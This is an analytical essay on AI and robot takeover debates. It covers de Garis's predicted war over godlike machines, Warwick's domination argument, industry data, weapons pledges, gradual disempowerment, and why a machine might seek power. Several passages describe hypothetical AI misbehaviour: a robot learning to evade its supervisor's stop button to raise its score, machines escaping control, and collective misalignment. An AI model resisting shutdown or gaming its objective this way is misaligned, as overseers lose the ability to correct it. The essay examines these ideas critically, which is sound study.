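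### The Cosmists' six arguments

The Cosmists argue from the size of the universe. A person lives for about 80 years in a cosmos that is billions of years old and holds a trillion trillion stars, and de Garis thinks this makes human preoccupations seem "pathetic". Artilects could explore the universe, understand it and reshape it. But size is a poor measure of importance, because by that measure artilects would be trivial too. Even a machine as big as an asteroid is tiny beside a galaxy.

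Cosmism would also give scientists a religion. De Garis expects most Cosmists to regard traditional faiths as superstition but still have religious impulses, which a vision this grand could satisfy. That may well explain why someone would become a Cosmist, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the danger.

Another argument appeals to destiny. It holds that building artilects would mean building gods, and that humanity would be the "stepping stone" to a higher form of being. Moravec and Sutton made gentler versions of this argument. But evolution does not rank species from lower to higher, and bacteria are as much its product as humans are. Any duty to create humanity's successor would therefore need a basis other than biology.

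De Garis argues next that people will build artilects because curiosity and striving are in our genes, and not building them would go against human nature. But fear is also in our genes, and he uses it to explain why the Terrans oppose artilects. If a large part of humanity would go to war to stop artilects from being built, the urge to build them can hardly make the outcome inevitable.

The argument from economic momentum is stronger. De Garis expected artificial brains and intelligent robots to become the world's largest industry, and therefore very hard to stop. AI has not reached that size, but so much investment already depends on it that a government would find it painful to halt.

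His last argument is military. He expected China to overtake the United States as the dominant power and the rivalry between them to get worse. Neither defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in "intelligent soldier robot design", he argued, so both would become entrenched Cosmists.

The rivalry between the United States and China is real, and the United States is now setting up a command for autonomous warfare. But a general who wants better soldier robots than China's wants machines that take orders, not a godlike machine that has no need of generals. Competition does encourage haste. Even if there are no Cosmists in either country's defense ministry, each side may accept a less reliable machine, or give it more freedom than it would like, for fear that the other will do so first.

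De Garis also expected military research to lead and commercial products to follow, as he thought they had for over a century. With AI, companies have mostly led, and armed forces adapt systems built for ordinary customers.

Human striving, economic momentum and military rivalry are reasons to expect that somebody will build artilects, but they don't show that building them is desirable. A Terran could accept all three reasons and be more frightened as a result.

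### A Cosmist who raises the alarm

"Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," de Garis wrote in the 2001 book. For about ten years he had presented both cases evenly, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose when he would not choose himself. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that human extinction would be a smaller tragedy than artilects never being born, though he admitted that this sounds monstrous.

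He explains his view with a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago, when only bacteria live there, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There would be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. He argues that if this would have been a tragedy, so would preventing whatever artilects might create, even though we are too dim to imagine it. He concedes that the rise of complex life was "no picnic for the bacteria". Yet bacteria still exist in enormous numbers, many of them inside us. The story may be a reason to let something new arise, but it does not show that the extinction of what came before would be acceptable.

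De Garis was frightened too. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He wrote the book so that humanity could stop Cosmists like him if it wanted to, though he hoped it would not. Meanwhile he kept building artificial brains, arguing that near-human intelligence was decades away and that simpler machines would be useful.

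He is apparently still torn. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, which summarises a later interview, describes him as impressed by current AI systems and treating them almost as intellectual companions, but he doubts that people can guarantee control over machines that keep improving themselves.

### Why the even vote is weak evidence

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe us out. He had expected about 10% to say yes. Instead, the vote usually split between 40/60 and 60/40, and he took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

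The people who voted had chosen to attend a talk about godlike machines, so they were probably more interested in them than most. They had just listened to an enthusiast, and the question itself called the machines "godlike". Voting yes had no consequences for them. De Garis does not report how many audiences he asked or how many people were in them. He also made people he describes as mostly "highly ambivalent" choose yes or no, so an even split does not show that they would fight over the question.

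He didn't rely on the vote either when he imagined how the conflict would develop. His "gut feeling" in the 2001 book was that most people would side with the Terrans once they were really afraid.

### Do the numbers add up?

De Garis says he "proves" that artilects would have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above ours. He does this by dividing an estimate of their processing speed by an estimate of the human brain's, which he puts at 10¹⁶ bits per second.

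| | Bits per second | How de Garis gets there | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits a second | The sum is right, but the inputs are rough |
| Handheld artilect | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ atoms, one bit on each, switching 10¹⁵ times a second | His inputs give 10³⁹. An apple has nearer 10²⁵ atoms, which happens to restore his answer |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁵² | The same method, with more atoms | About right for a rock 600 metres wide. His 2001 essay gave 10⁵⁵ |

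De Garis's estimate for the brain assumes that every connection signals at its maximum rate all the time, which no brain does, but a connection between brain cells also does more than pass on a bit. Moravec's estimate was a thousand times lower, though he counted calculations, and a single calculation can involve many bits. The exact figure hardly matters now, because one top-end AI chip handles more than 10¹⁶ bits a second, enough to match a brain by de Garis's measure, and data centres contain many such chips.

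The handheld machine has much bigger problems. De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by 2020. He got this by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Physicists have stored a bit on a single atom, but only in a laboratory and close to absolute zero. The densest memory cards on sale hold about two terabytes and weigh a fraction of a gram, or very roughly a billion atoms per bit, counting the casing. Getting down to one atom would take 30 more doublings, which would take until the 2080s at one every two years.

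Heat is another obstacle. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that an ordinary computer this fast would explode, so he proposed reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and, he said, "does not generate heat". In theory it can bring the heat very close to zero, but only by running slowly, and his figures depend on every atom switching in a millionth of a billionth of a second.

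The asteroid would also have trouble thinking as a single mind, because each of its atoms would switch about two billion times before a signal could cross the asteroid, even at the speed of light.

De Garis also cites quantum computing, which he says can do 2ᴺ things at once with N quantum bits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of 2ᴺ states, but measuring it gives only one result, so it has a large advantage only on certain kinds of problem.

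Even if somebody could build all this hardware, its speed alone would not make it intelligent. De Garis concedes this in his essay, calling speed and size prerequisites. He thought the rest would come from neuroscience, once researchers had used molecule-sized robots to learn how the brain works. AI developers instead trained large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, without first working out how the brain works.

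Very capable machines arrived sooner than de Garis expected, on far less powerful hardware than he thought they might use. His worry about unpredictability still applies, because training, though different from the random evolution he had in mind, also produces systems whose behaviour their makers cannot fully explain or predict.

### Billions of dead, from three wars

De Garis bases his forecast of billions of deaths on a graph of three past wars. He gives one million dead for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, and extends the trend to the late twenty-first century. The arithmetic works, since a fifty- to hundredfold rise between 1815 and 1945, repeated over another 130 years, would give between 2.5 and 10 billion deaths.

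But three points can't establish a trend, and de Garis chose which three to use. Historians commonly put the Napoleonic death toll at several million, which makes the slope less steep. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people. De Garis gives the same figure for the First World War, which was fought half a century later with more advanced weapons. No war since 1945 has come close to the toll of the Second World War. The world's population also more than doubled between 1815 and 1945, which accounts for part of the rise.

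He didn't really need the graph to show how deadly a great war could be, since a full-scale nuclear war could kill billions of people with weapons that already exist. But neither the graph nor the existence of those weapons is evidence of whether people would fight a war over artilects.

### Would people fight this war?

The war would happen only if Terrans refused to accept any risk of extinction, however small. But people who felt that strongly would also have good reason to avoid a war fought with self-copying machines. De Garis sees the irony that humanity might nearly destroy itself to avoid being destroyed, but answers that people are more likely to survive a war with each other than an attack by artilects. This is reasonable if the artilects are likely to attack, but he told one reader that the chance "may be remote".

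He considered eight ways war might be avoided and judged none of them probable enough to rely on. They included Cosmism dying out, the Terrans crushing it easily, everybody becoming a Cyborg, the artilects leaving for deep space, and alien artilects destroying ours. He found it "definitely" plausible that people would get used to the artilects and that the artilects would then leave, but he thought no responsible Terran leader would take that risk.

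His list leaves out the possibility that governments agree on limits and inspect each other's laboratories, even if they argue about it for decades. He expected a ban at some point but thought builders would evade it by working in basements. That looks less likely today because developers train the most capable AI systems in huge data centres, which use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide. If the necessary computing became much cheaper, his objection would be stronger.

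Timing is a more serious problem for his forecast. The war he predicted could happen only if there were a long period in which machines were clever enough to terrify people but not to defeat them. De Garis admitted that if machines suddenly began to improve themselves, they could escape human control "in seconds" and the debate would become irrelevant. He doubted that this would happen within 50 years or so. Half of that time has passed, and AI has advanced much faster than he expected, which leaves less time to raise a Terran army. People do campaign against building superintelligence, as he foresaw, but mostly through petitions and proposed laws.

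Other researchers disagreed with de Garis at the time. J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, argued in a debate with him that the rise of AI would create a utopia, according to IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009). The AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissed de Garis's predictions as "entertaining science fiction horror stories", according to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*. Malcolm's description seems about right for the asteroid colony, but it is too harsh when applied to the question of whether anybody could predict what an artilect would do.

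### Kevin Warwick's case for machine domination

Warwick (1997) summarised his case in *Come in humans, your time is up*, a newspaper article that appeared the day after his book *March of the Machines* came out. He pointed out that many animals are stronger or faster than people, but people dominate because they are more intelligent. He argued that machines will become more intelligent than people and will therefore dominate them, and that we should expect slavery, "human farms" and perhaps a life as pets.

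Warwick thought machines' differences from people would be an advantage. For example, a network can spread intelligent decisions over a wide area, and he argued that a brain has no comparable room to grow. He did not claim that machines would think as people do or be conscious in the way that people are.

Warwick expected companies to keep automating because it saves them money. He also described a defence system that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless aircraft without any human action. If the system were intelligent, it might decide to fire before the enemy did, especially if the enemy had a similar system. Each side would have reason to make its machine cleverer and quicker to act, because the side with the cleverest machine would win. A country that switched its system off would be exposed to attack. He thought the internet was already impossible to switch off because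 it was too big and people depended on it too much.

The weakest step in the argument is from intelligence to domination. Andrew (1999), reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine*, a revised version of the book, noticed that Warwick mostly treats intelligence as the power to dominate. If intelligence means that, the most intelligent beings dominate by definition, but skill at chess alone doesn't show that machines are becoming more intelligent in this sense. Sutton's claim that the most intelligent beings will gain power has a similar gap.

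In an interview, Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, Warwick credited human dominance to intelligence "coupled with the power to do something about it". To dominate, an intelligent machine therefore also needs weapons, money or some other means of acting, which people must provide or the machine must take. His automatic defence system is a good example of people providing such means.

Andrew also objected that Warwick had compared rebel machines with unaided human brains, when they would face people working with all the machines that had stayed loyal. This makes a takeover less likely. It is a good reply as long as the other machines do stay loyal, but if the same company had trained all of them in the same way, they might share the same misalignment.

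Andrew thought Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting an imminent and deliberate takeover. He was more worried that people would use machines against each other, ignore harmful side effects or become too dependent on systems with hidden faults.

The forecast went far beyond what the robots in Warwick's laboratory could do. His best-known robots, the Seven Dwarfs, could avoid obstacles, look for a charging station, exchange simple signals and learn a little.

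His dates also changed. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reports that he said a takeover could begin by the end of the twenty-first century, and that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years. Around the turn of the century, according to *ROBOT*, a mailing-list copy of a CNN story, he told CNN that he saw no reason why machines would not be more intelligent than humans in 20 to 30 years, which would be between about 2020 and 2030. His shorter estimate now looks good for a great deal of intellectual work, but the human farms have not appeared.

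### A warning is not a wish

Warwick meant the subtitle of *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* as a warning, though it could easily sound like a boast. In the book, he called for an urgent anti-proliferation treaty, presumably like the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Unlike Moravec, he expected a nasty outcome and wanted people to prevent it.

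His warning was also flawed. In 1995 he had said that machines might take over, but by 1997 he was writing that "we will ultimately lose control altogether". A treaty could help only if that outcome were not certain. People who want to be heard are tempted to present a possibility as a certainty.

*Slaves of the machines*, Times Higher Education's review of a later book by Warwick, gives his view that our only hope is to become cyborgs, combining the abilities of computers and human brains. Salon (1999) described him as building implants for his own body. This makes him hard to place in de Garis's scheme. De Garis's website billed their meeting in Zurich in March 2000 as a Cosmist firing the first shot at a Terran, according to Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis*, but real Terrans would have opposed Warwick too.

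De Garis is harder to classify than Moravec or Warwick because he warned against the war but wanted the machines he thought would cause it. Quoting only one of these views would misrepresent him.

### The reply from Britain's AI society

In December 2000 Warwick was about to give the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a famous British series for young people. The country's oldest and largest AI society, whose full name is the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour, objected publicly through its committee. Writing on its behalf in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to tell the future as an astrologer uses astronomy. The committee also called Penrose a computologer, for making the opposite prediction.

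The committee said that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI and that he was not a spokesman for the subject. It also complained about his stunts. A doctor had put a microchip under his skin so that he could communicate with computers, and Warwick had called himself a cyborg. The committee said that a badge on his shirt would have done the same job. It wanted a reasoned debate instead of "tantalising stories", but it did not want to silence him.

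Much of this was fair. Warwick had presented a possibility as a certainty, based on some small robots and a flawed argument. The committee was probably right about majority opinion in 2000, although it cited no survey. But majority opinion is not a very good guide to something that has never happened. Many leading AI researchers have since warned in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

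Its comparison with astrology has aged badly, because computing power and military competition do affect what machines can do and what people use them for, whereas the planets don't influence people's lives. Warwick was right that machines could surpass people at difficult intellectual work without resembling them, and that people's dependence on machines would make them hard to switch off. He later described a much more believable danger than human farms, telling an interviewer in BCS's *i cyborg transcript part 2* that people would probably defer to AI more and more without realising it.

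The committee declined to make any predictions about the long-term future of AI. Its members would instead automate particular tasks that people use intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, harmonising melodies, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters. AI systems now prove hard theorems, predict the structures of most proteins and beat every grandmaster. The researchers who worked on those tasks were among the people best placed to say where they might lead, but in 2000 their society left that discussion to Warwick.

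## How do these views differ from what most roboticists are trying to do?

Most robots weld, lift, sort or clean, and most roboticists are trying to make them do these jobs faster, more cheaply or more safely. Very little of this work has anything to do with who holds political power.

### What do robots actually do?

Factories had a record five million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation, the industry's trade body, expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029.

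Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, gives the worldwide split between industries for 2024:

| Industry | Robots installed in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 128,899 | 24% |
| Cars | 126,088 | 23% |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 | 16% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 26,491 | 5% |
| Food and drink | 20,792 | 4% |
| All others | 77,752 | 14% |
| Unknown | 73,277 | 14% |

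People still far outnumber robots in factories. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, or about one robot for every nine employees.

Outside the factory, the industry speaks of "service robots". The international standard definition, which the International Federation of Robotics (2026) quotes, is a robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Businesses bought almost 250,000 of these in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and 117,500 of them moved goods around. Reception and guide robots came second and floor cleaners third. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, mostly for household chores. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids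 were sold, and most humanoids in use do specialised work, often with a person operating them remotely. (The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the real totals are presumably higher.)

None of the federation's headline categories is for weapons, and Ukraine alone makes millions of drones. The figures are a good guide to what the civilian industry sells, but not to how many armed machines exist.

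### What the industry says it wants

The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) sets out what American roboticists would like public money for, with contributors from dozens of universities, companies and government laboratories. Its main argument is that there are too few workers. It cites seven available workers for every ten open jobs and predicts that the shortage will get worse as the population ages. Some of its examples are domestic, such as a robot that could detect a burst pipe while the owner is on holiday and turn off the nearest valve. Farmers already buy more than six thousand milking robots a year, which typically cut the cost of milking a cow by 10%.

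The roadmap also calls for more autonomous robots, for a practical reason. Many old people will need help getting from a bed to a wheelchair, and there won't be enough carers. Remotely controlled robots would not solve this shortage if each one needed its own human operator.

An earlier edition of *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021) described the industry's purpose in its traditional phrase, as helping people with work that is dirty, dull or dangerous. China's reasons are similar. *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) describes a labour shortage there too, and a national plan that treats robots as a main driver of economic growth.

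People in the robotics industry do sometimes talk about dominance. At a launch in Washington in February, the head of the trade group AUVSI (2026) said, "Dominance in this industry will determine who leads the next industrial revolution." In Semafor's *US robot-makers' push to counter China 'in a hold'*, the chief executive of the humanoid maker Apptronik says that robotics will "define the future for the species". Both men were asking the US government to help American companies compete with Chinese ones, though out of context either remark could pass for something Hugo de Garis's Cosmists might say.

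### A picking robot, and what it would need to dominate anyone

Engineers could write the whole specification for a robot arm that picks goods in a warehouse on one page. The table compares that specification with what a machine meant to dominate people would need.

| | Warehouse picking robot | Machine meant to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move the ordered item from a bin to a box | Open-ended: stay in control, whatever happens |
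| Measure of success | Correct items per hour, minus a penalty for damage | Whether people obey |
| Authority over people | None | Gives orders and can punish refusal |
| Reach | Items under 5 kg inside a fenced cell | Anywhere people might resist |
| Supplies | Electricity and spare parts from its owner | Its own power, parts and replacements |
| Stop button | Cuts power to the motors until a person restarts it | Nobody can press it, or pressing it does nothing |

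The goals in the left-hand column are hard enough. If the arm attempts 600 picks an hour and succeeds at 99.5% of them, it still fails three times an hour, perhaps because a bag has slumped or two boxes have stuck together, and someone has to sort out each failure. One person could look after several such arms. At a 95% success rate, though, each arm would fail 30 times an hour and have little advantage over a human picker.

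A shortage of training data makes those last few percent hard to achieve. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) contrasts language models, which typically train on trillions of fragments of text, with one of the big shared collections of robot data, which has about a million recorded episodes. The units aren't really comparable, but the text was already on the internet, whereas people have to collect robot data by moving real robots.

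Making the arm better at picking doesn't move it into the right-hand column, because even a perfect picking robot would have no authority over anybody and no way to get its own electricity. To dominate people, it would need several additions that don't help with picking.

But some of those additions, such as authority over people, do help with other things customers want. The software that tells warehouse workers where to walk, and measures how quickly they get there, already has more authority over people than the picking arm. A general-purpose robot would also need broader goals than the arm. Moravec's example of such a goal, "earn a living", has no obvious point at which the robot should stop.

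Resistance to the stop button could also arise by accident. Suppose engineers train a robot to make as many picks as possible, and every press of the button lowers its score. A fixed arm can't prevent this, because the button works through a separate circuit that its software can't affect. A mobile robot with cameras might learn to score higher by staying away from the supervisor who keeps stopping it. It would do this because its makers forgot to keep stops from lowering its score, not because it hated the supervisor or wanted power.

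### Five tests

The comparison suggests some questions to ask about any robot, whatever its makers say about it:

1. Can somebody say when the job is finished?
2. Can the machine order people about, or hurt those who refuse?
3. Could it prevent people from switching it off, and would it do better by its own measure if it did?
4. Can it get more money, power or copies of itself without anyone's approval?
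5. Who can change its instructions, and who can overrule that person?

The answers to all five questions are reassuring for a robot vacuum cleaner. Nearly all of them would be worrying for the research companies that Moravec imagined running wild in space. The answers are mixed for an attack drone that chooses its own targets. Its job has an end and it can't build another drone, but it can kill people, so much depends on the fifth question. If the answer is one general whom nobody can overrule, the worry is that the general will stage a coup.

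These tests are about a machine's design, so they are only as good as people's knowledge of it. Engineers can read the specification of a stop circuit, but they can't read a trained network's aims in the same way. A software update can also quickly change several of the answers. And since the tests are applied to one machine at a time, they could miss a danger that comes from many machines together.

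### What roboticists say about takeover

In Robohub's *Automation, not domination* (2014), Chad Jenkins, then a roboticist at Brown University, and his student Alexandra Peseri answered "Never!" to the question of a robot takeover. They thought it was better to ask which tasks to automate and how to combine a machine's reliability with a person's judgement. They were more afraid of people abusing robots, and mentioned a man who had planned to fly a remote-controlled aircraft into the Pentagon.

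Their "never" depended on the claim that human perception and decision-making were "eons beyond" anything engineers could automate. That claim has become hard to defend for AI, though less so for robots. Their worry about human abuse holds up better because it doesn't depend on machines remaining unintelligent.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the best-known argument against alarm in a November 2014 essay titled "Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat". He argued that people were alarmed because they mistook real progress on narrow problems, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own. He thought that, with spectacular luck, there might be AI with the intentions of a lizard within thirty years, and he considered it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred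 years.

He was right that skill at one task doesn't come with a desire for power, as the picking robot illustrates. But he was wrong to look for malevolence. The mobile robot that dodges its supervisor has no ill will, yet a much more capable machine with the same fault could be dangerous. His timetable also looks far too slow.

Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, was nearly as calm. In a 2014 newspaper article, he described five things that would all have to happen, one after another, for disaster to follow. People would have to build AI equal to a human, the AI would have to understand how it worked, use that understanding to make itself superintelligent, and start consuming resources (by accident or out of malice), and people would have to fail to shut it down. He concluded that the risk was improbable, though not impossible.

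How reassuring this is depends on how likely each step is. If each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%, but this rises to about 59% if each has a 90% chance. The first step looks more likely now than it did in 2014. A takeover also might not need every step, since an AI system could gain power without fully understanding its own workings.

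Winfield and his colleagues programmed a small robot to predict the results of its actions and to stop another robot, which stood in for a person, from rolling into a hole. It did well when one "person" was in danger, but when there were two, it took so long to choose between them in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in. In 2018 Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that a small change to the code of an ethical robot could make it competitive or even aggressive. A robot that can work out what would help people also has much of what it needs to harm them, so it matters who can edit the code.

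Winfield also helped write a set of British principles for robotics in 2010. They describe robots as tools, make humans responsible for them, and oppose robots designed mainly to kill, with a large exception for those designed "in the interests of national security".

### Roboticists who wanted to talk about it

Some roboticists would rather not discuss a takeover at all. For *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, a Business Insider reporter approached four prominent figures in the field, and all declined. A fifth person, who was not named, said colleagues feared for their credibility and felt they had already explained the matter well enough.

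Others thought this was a mistake. Frank Tobe, who edited the trade publication the Robot Report, wanted to set limits on future robots while there was still time. He put the choice as "Superman or valet?" and preferred the valet, but feared that defence departments would choose Superman. Andra Keay, who ran the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, worried that people might end up in a worse world by overlooking gradual economic and ethical changes, but she didn't expect a war between humans and machines.

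In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, the bioengineer Daniel Wolpert said it was reasonable to be concerned about robots that surpass people and then design better robots, though he thought a machine with a person's creative intelligence was unlikely within 50 years. The astronomer Martin Rees wanted to keep robots as "idiot savants", superb at calculation but unable to outwit anyone. Rees's approach would do well on the five tests, but it is the opposite of what the makers of general-purpose robots are now trying to sell.

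Nobody seems to have surveyed roboticists about takeover, so any claim about what "most roboticists" want has to rest on what they build and what they seek funding to build. The closest substitute is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Roboticists may hold different views, and the researchers who chose to answer may not be typical even of their own field.

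### Military money

Armies have paid for robots almost from the start. The Pentagon's research agency funded Shakey, which in the 1960s became the first mobile robot to plan its own actions, and later BigDog, a four-legged pack carrier from Boston Dynamics. iRobot sold vacuum cleaners to households and bomb-disposal robots to the US Army at the same time. Jenkins, who said "never", had won research awards from the US Navy and Air Force.

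Researchers can take military money without wanting to build weapons. Military agencies pay for a lot of basic research, and a robot that defuses bombs saves lives. But it is hard to sort roboticists into peaceful and military ones by who funds them. The Defense Department set up the main US institute for factory robotics in 2017, and it favours projects with possible defence uses. The 2024 roadmap lists contributors from Boston Dynamics, which opposes arming its robots, and from Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog appeared at an army trade show in 2021 with a rifle on its back.

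Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility* (2011) that his colleagues should acknowledge their "complicity" in military robots even if they refuse military money. He reasoned that someone will eventually put any worthwhile idea into a weapon.

This is right as a prediction, but "complicity" is too blunt a word. Someone who writes better vision software for a picking robot can foresee that an army might use it, but has done much less to bring that about than someone who designs a drone's targeting system. If everybody is equally complicit, the word doesn't help anyone decide what to work on. Arkin's practical advice, that roboticists should lead the public debate instead of leaving it to others, is still sound without the word.

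Arkin worked on lethal robots in the hope of making war less cruel. Machines don't get frightened or angry, and he thought that robots with built-in rules might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He did not oppose an outright ban. He also listed objections to his own work: there might be no one to hold responsible for a robot's war crimes, governments might go to war more readily, and armed forces might be reluctant to let a robot refuse an order.

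That last objection is a serious difficulty for anyone worried about takeover. A robot that could refuse to fire on civilians would be some protection against a general who wanted to seize power. But it would also sometimes disobey its commander, and the engineers would have to be very sure that it refused only the orders it should.

Arkin knew that his colleagues were uneasy. In 2007 he and Lilia Moshkina surveyed robotics researchers, soldiers, policymakers and members of the public about robots that kill. Respondents found these robots less acceptable as more control passed from a person to the machine.

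### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. The companies were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look for technical ways to prevent misuse. They also said they did not object to the technologies that governments already use to defend themselves.

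The pledge distinguished a machine that a company designs as a weapon from a general-purpose robot that somebody attaches a gun to. It therefore did not oppose military robots in general. The 2024 roadmap makes the same distinction, and says that arming general-purpose robots damages trust in everyone who works in robotics.

Boston Dynamics has done the most to turn the pledge into law. In 2023 it backed a Massachusetts bill to restrict the arming of robots, with exceptions for defence work. At AUVSI's launch in February 2026, it was on the panel about economic competitiveness. Ghost Robotics, which never signed the pledge, was on the defence panel.

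Unitree's experience shows how little a manufacturer can promise about what customers will do with its robots. In May 2024, during an exercise in Cambodia, the Chinese army displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked very much like one of Unitree's. The company denied selling to the military. An American firm has sold a robot dog with a flamethrower, apparently built on a Unitree body. Unitree may not have broken its word in either case, since anyone can buy a cheap robot dog and attach a weapon to it.

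The software half of the promise is even harder to keep. Open Robotics maintained the Robot Operating System, free software that much of the field uses, and the US Army already had its own military version before the pledge. Intrinsic, a company owned by Google's parent, bought Open Robotics' commercial arm two months after the letter, and Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath, another signer, in 2023. An open letter doesn't obviously bind new owners, and it doesn't apply to companies that never signed, including those that build humanoids for combat.

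Governments are also blurring the distinction by treating ordinary robots as a military matter. In July 2026 the US communications regulator barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and robot dogs, from the American market, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Companies can apply for an exception, which the Department of War grants or denies. In October President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Part of the reasoning, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026), is that factory robots help to build missiles, aircraft and ships. By this standard even a welding arm is a strategic asset, though it has nothing to do with a robot takeover.

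### Could people lose control with nobody aiming at it?

Most roboticists want to get a job done, and very few want machines to rule. But their aims are reassuring only if a takeover requires somebody to want it, and Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it doesn't.

Their argument starts from the reasons why large institutions serve people even as well as they do. Voting and shopping are part of it. Another part is that institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all of these can quit, strike or refuse. The danger then builds up in steps:

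1. AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more and more of this work.
2. Companies and governments that use them do better than those that don't, so the rest have to follow.
3. Institutions come to depend less on people, and have less reason to care what they want.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A rich automated industry, for example, can pay for the politics it prefers.
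5. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

This scenario doesn't require any machine to rebel or any engineer to be a Cosmist. Every robot could have a clear task and a working stop button, but pressing the button would mean losing the electricity supply, or losing to a competitor who hadn't pressed theirs. Moravec's customers, who agreed to one household upgrade after another, were in much the same position.

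Kulveit and his colleagues quote an earlier version of the idea from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure. In Critch and Russell's scenario, automated industries become able to sustain an economy without humans, and humanity dies out.

Oil states are a useful comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue don't need to tax their citizens much, and have often been less answerable to them. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had strong institutions before it found oil, so what people set up before the money arrives probably matters a lot.

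Democracies treat pensioners rather well even though they do no paid work, which supports the reply that people would still be protected because they would own the machines and have the vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, under governments that need those workers. Nobody knows how safe a pension would be in a country where no one had to work and the police and the army were machines too.

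A more hopeful reply is that AI could help people see the problem coming. If everyone had a capable adviser that was on their side, they could ask it which policies would leave them powerless. This would help with ignorance but do less about competition, where each company can see where things are heading and would still lose money by being the first to stop. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, as with child labour and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they needed laws that applied to everybody.

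*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the theory on different grounds, pointing out that gradual scenarios of this sort assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. That assumption needs defending, because advanced chips come from a few extremely complicated factories with suppliers all over the world, and a society with failing institutions might not be able to keep them running. The process could stall before it finished, though that would be a disaster of its own. The assumption is more plausible if institutions keep running smoothly but stop serving people.

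An economy that doesn't need people would have to mine, build, deliver and repair without them, but factories still employ dozens of people for every robot. As long as that is so, workers can bring a country to a halt. But much office work needs no robot, so clerks and programmers could lose their bargaining power long before electricians do. Soldiers and police officers have a different kind of bargaining power, because they can refuse to enforce a decision. A government could decide now to keep those jobs for people, even after machines can do them more cheaply.

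## Could machines take power by force on their own account?

Machines would need a reason to seize power for themselves and the means to do it. AI researchers have mostly argued about the reason, although the means are much easier to check.

### Where would a wish to dominate come from?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the best-known argument that machines would not want to take power. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not determine what the goal is. Animals try to survive because natural selection favoured the ones that did. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to rise in the group, so we tend to associate it with ambition. AI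 systems did not evolve this way, and their makers can choose their goals.

LeCun and Zador point to other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight, but over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and remark that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

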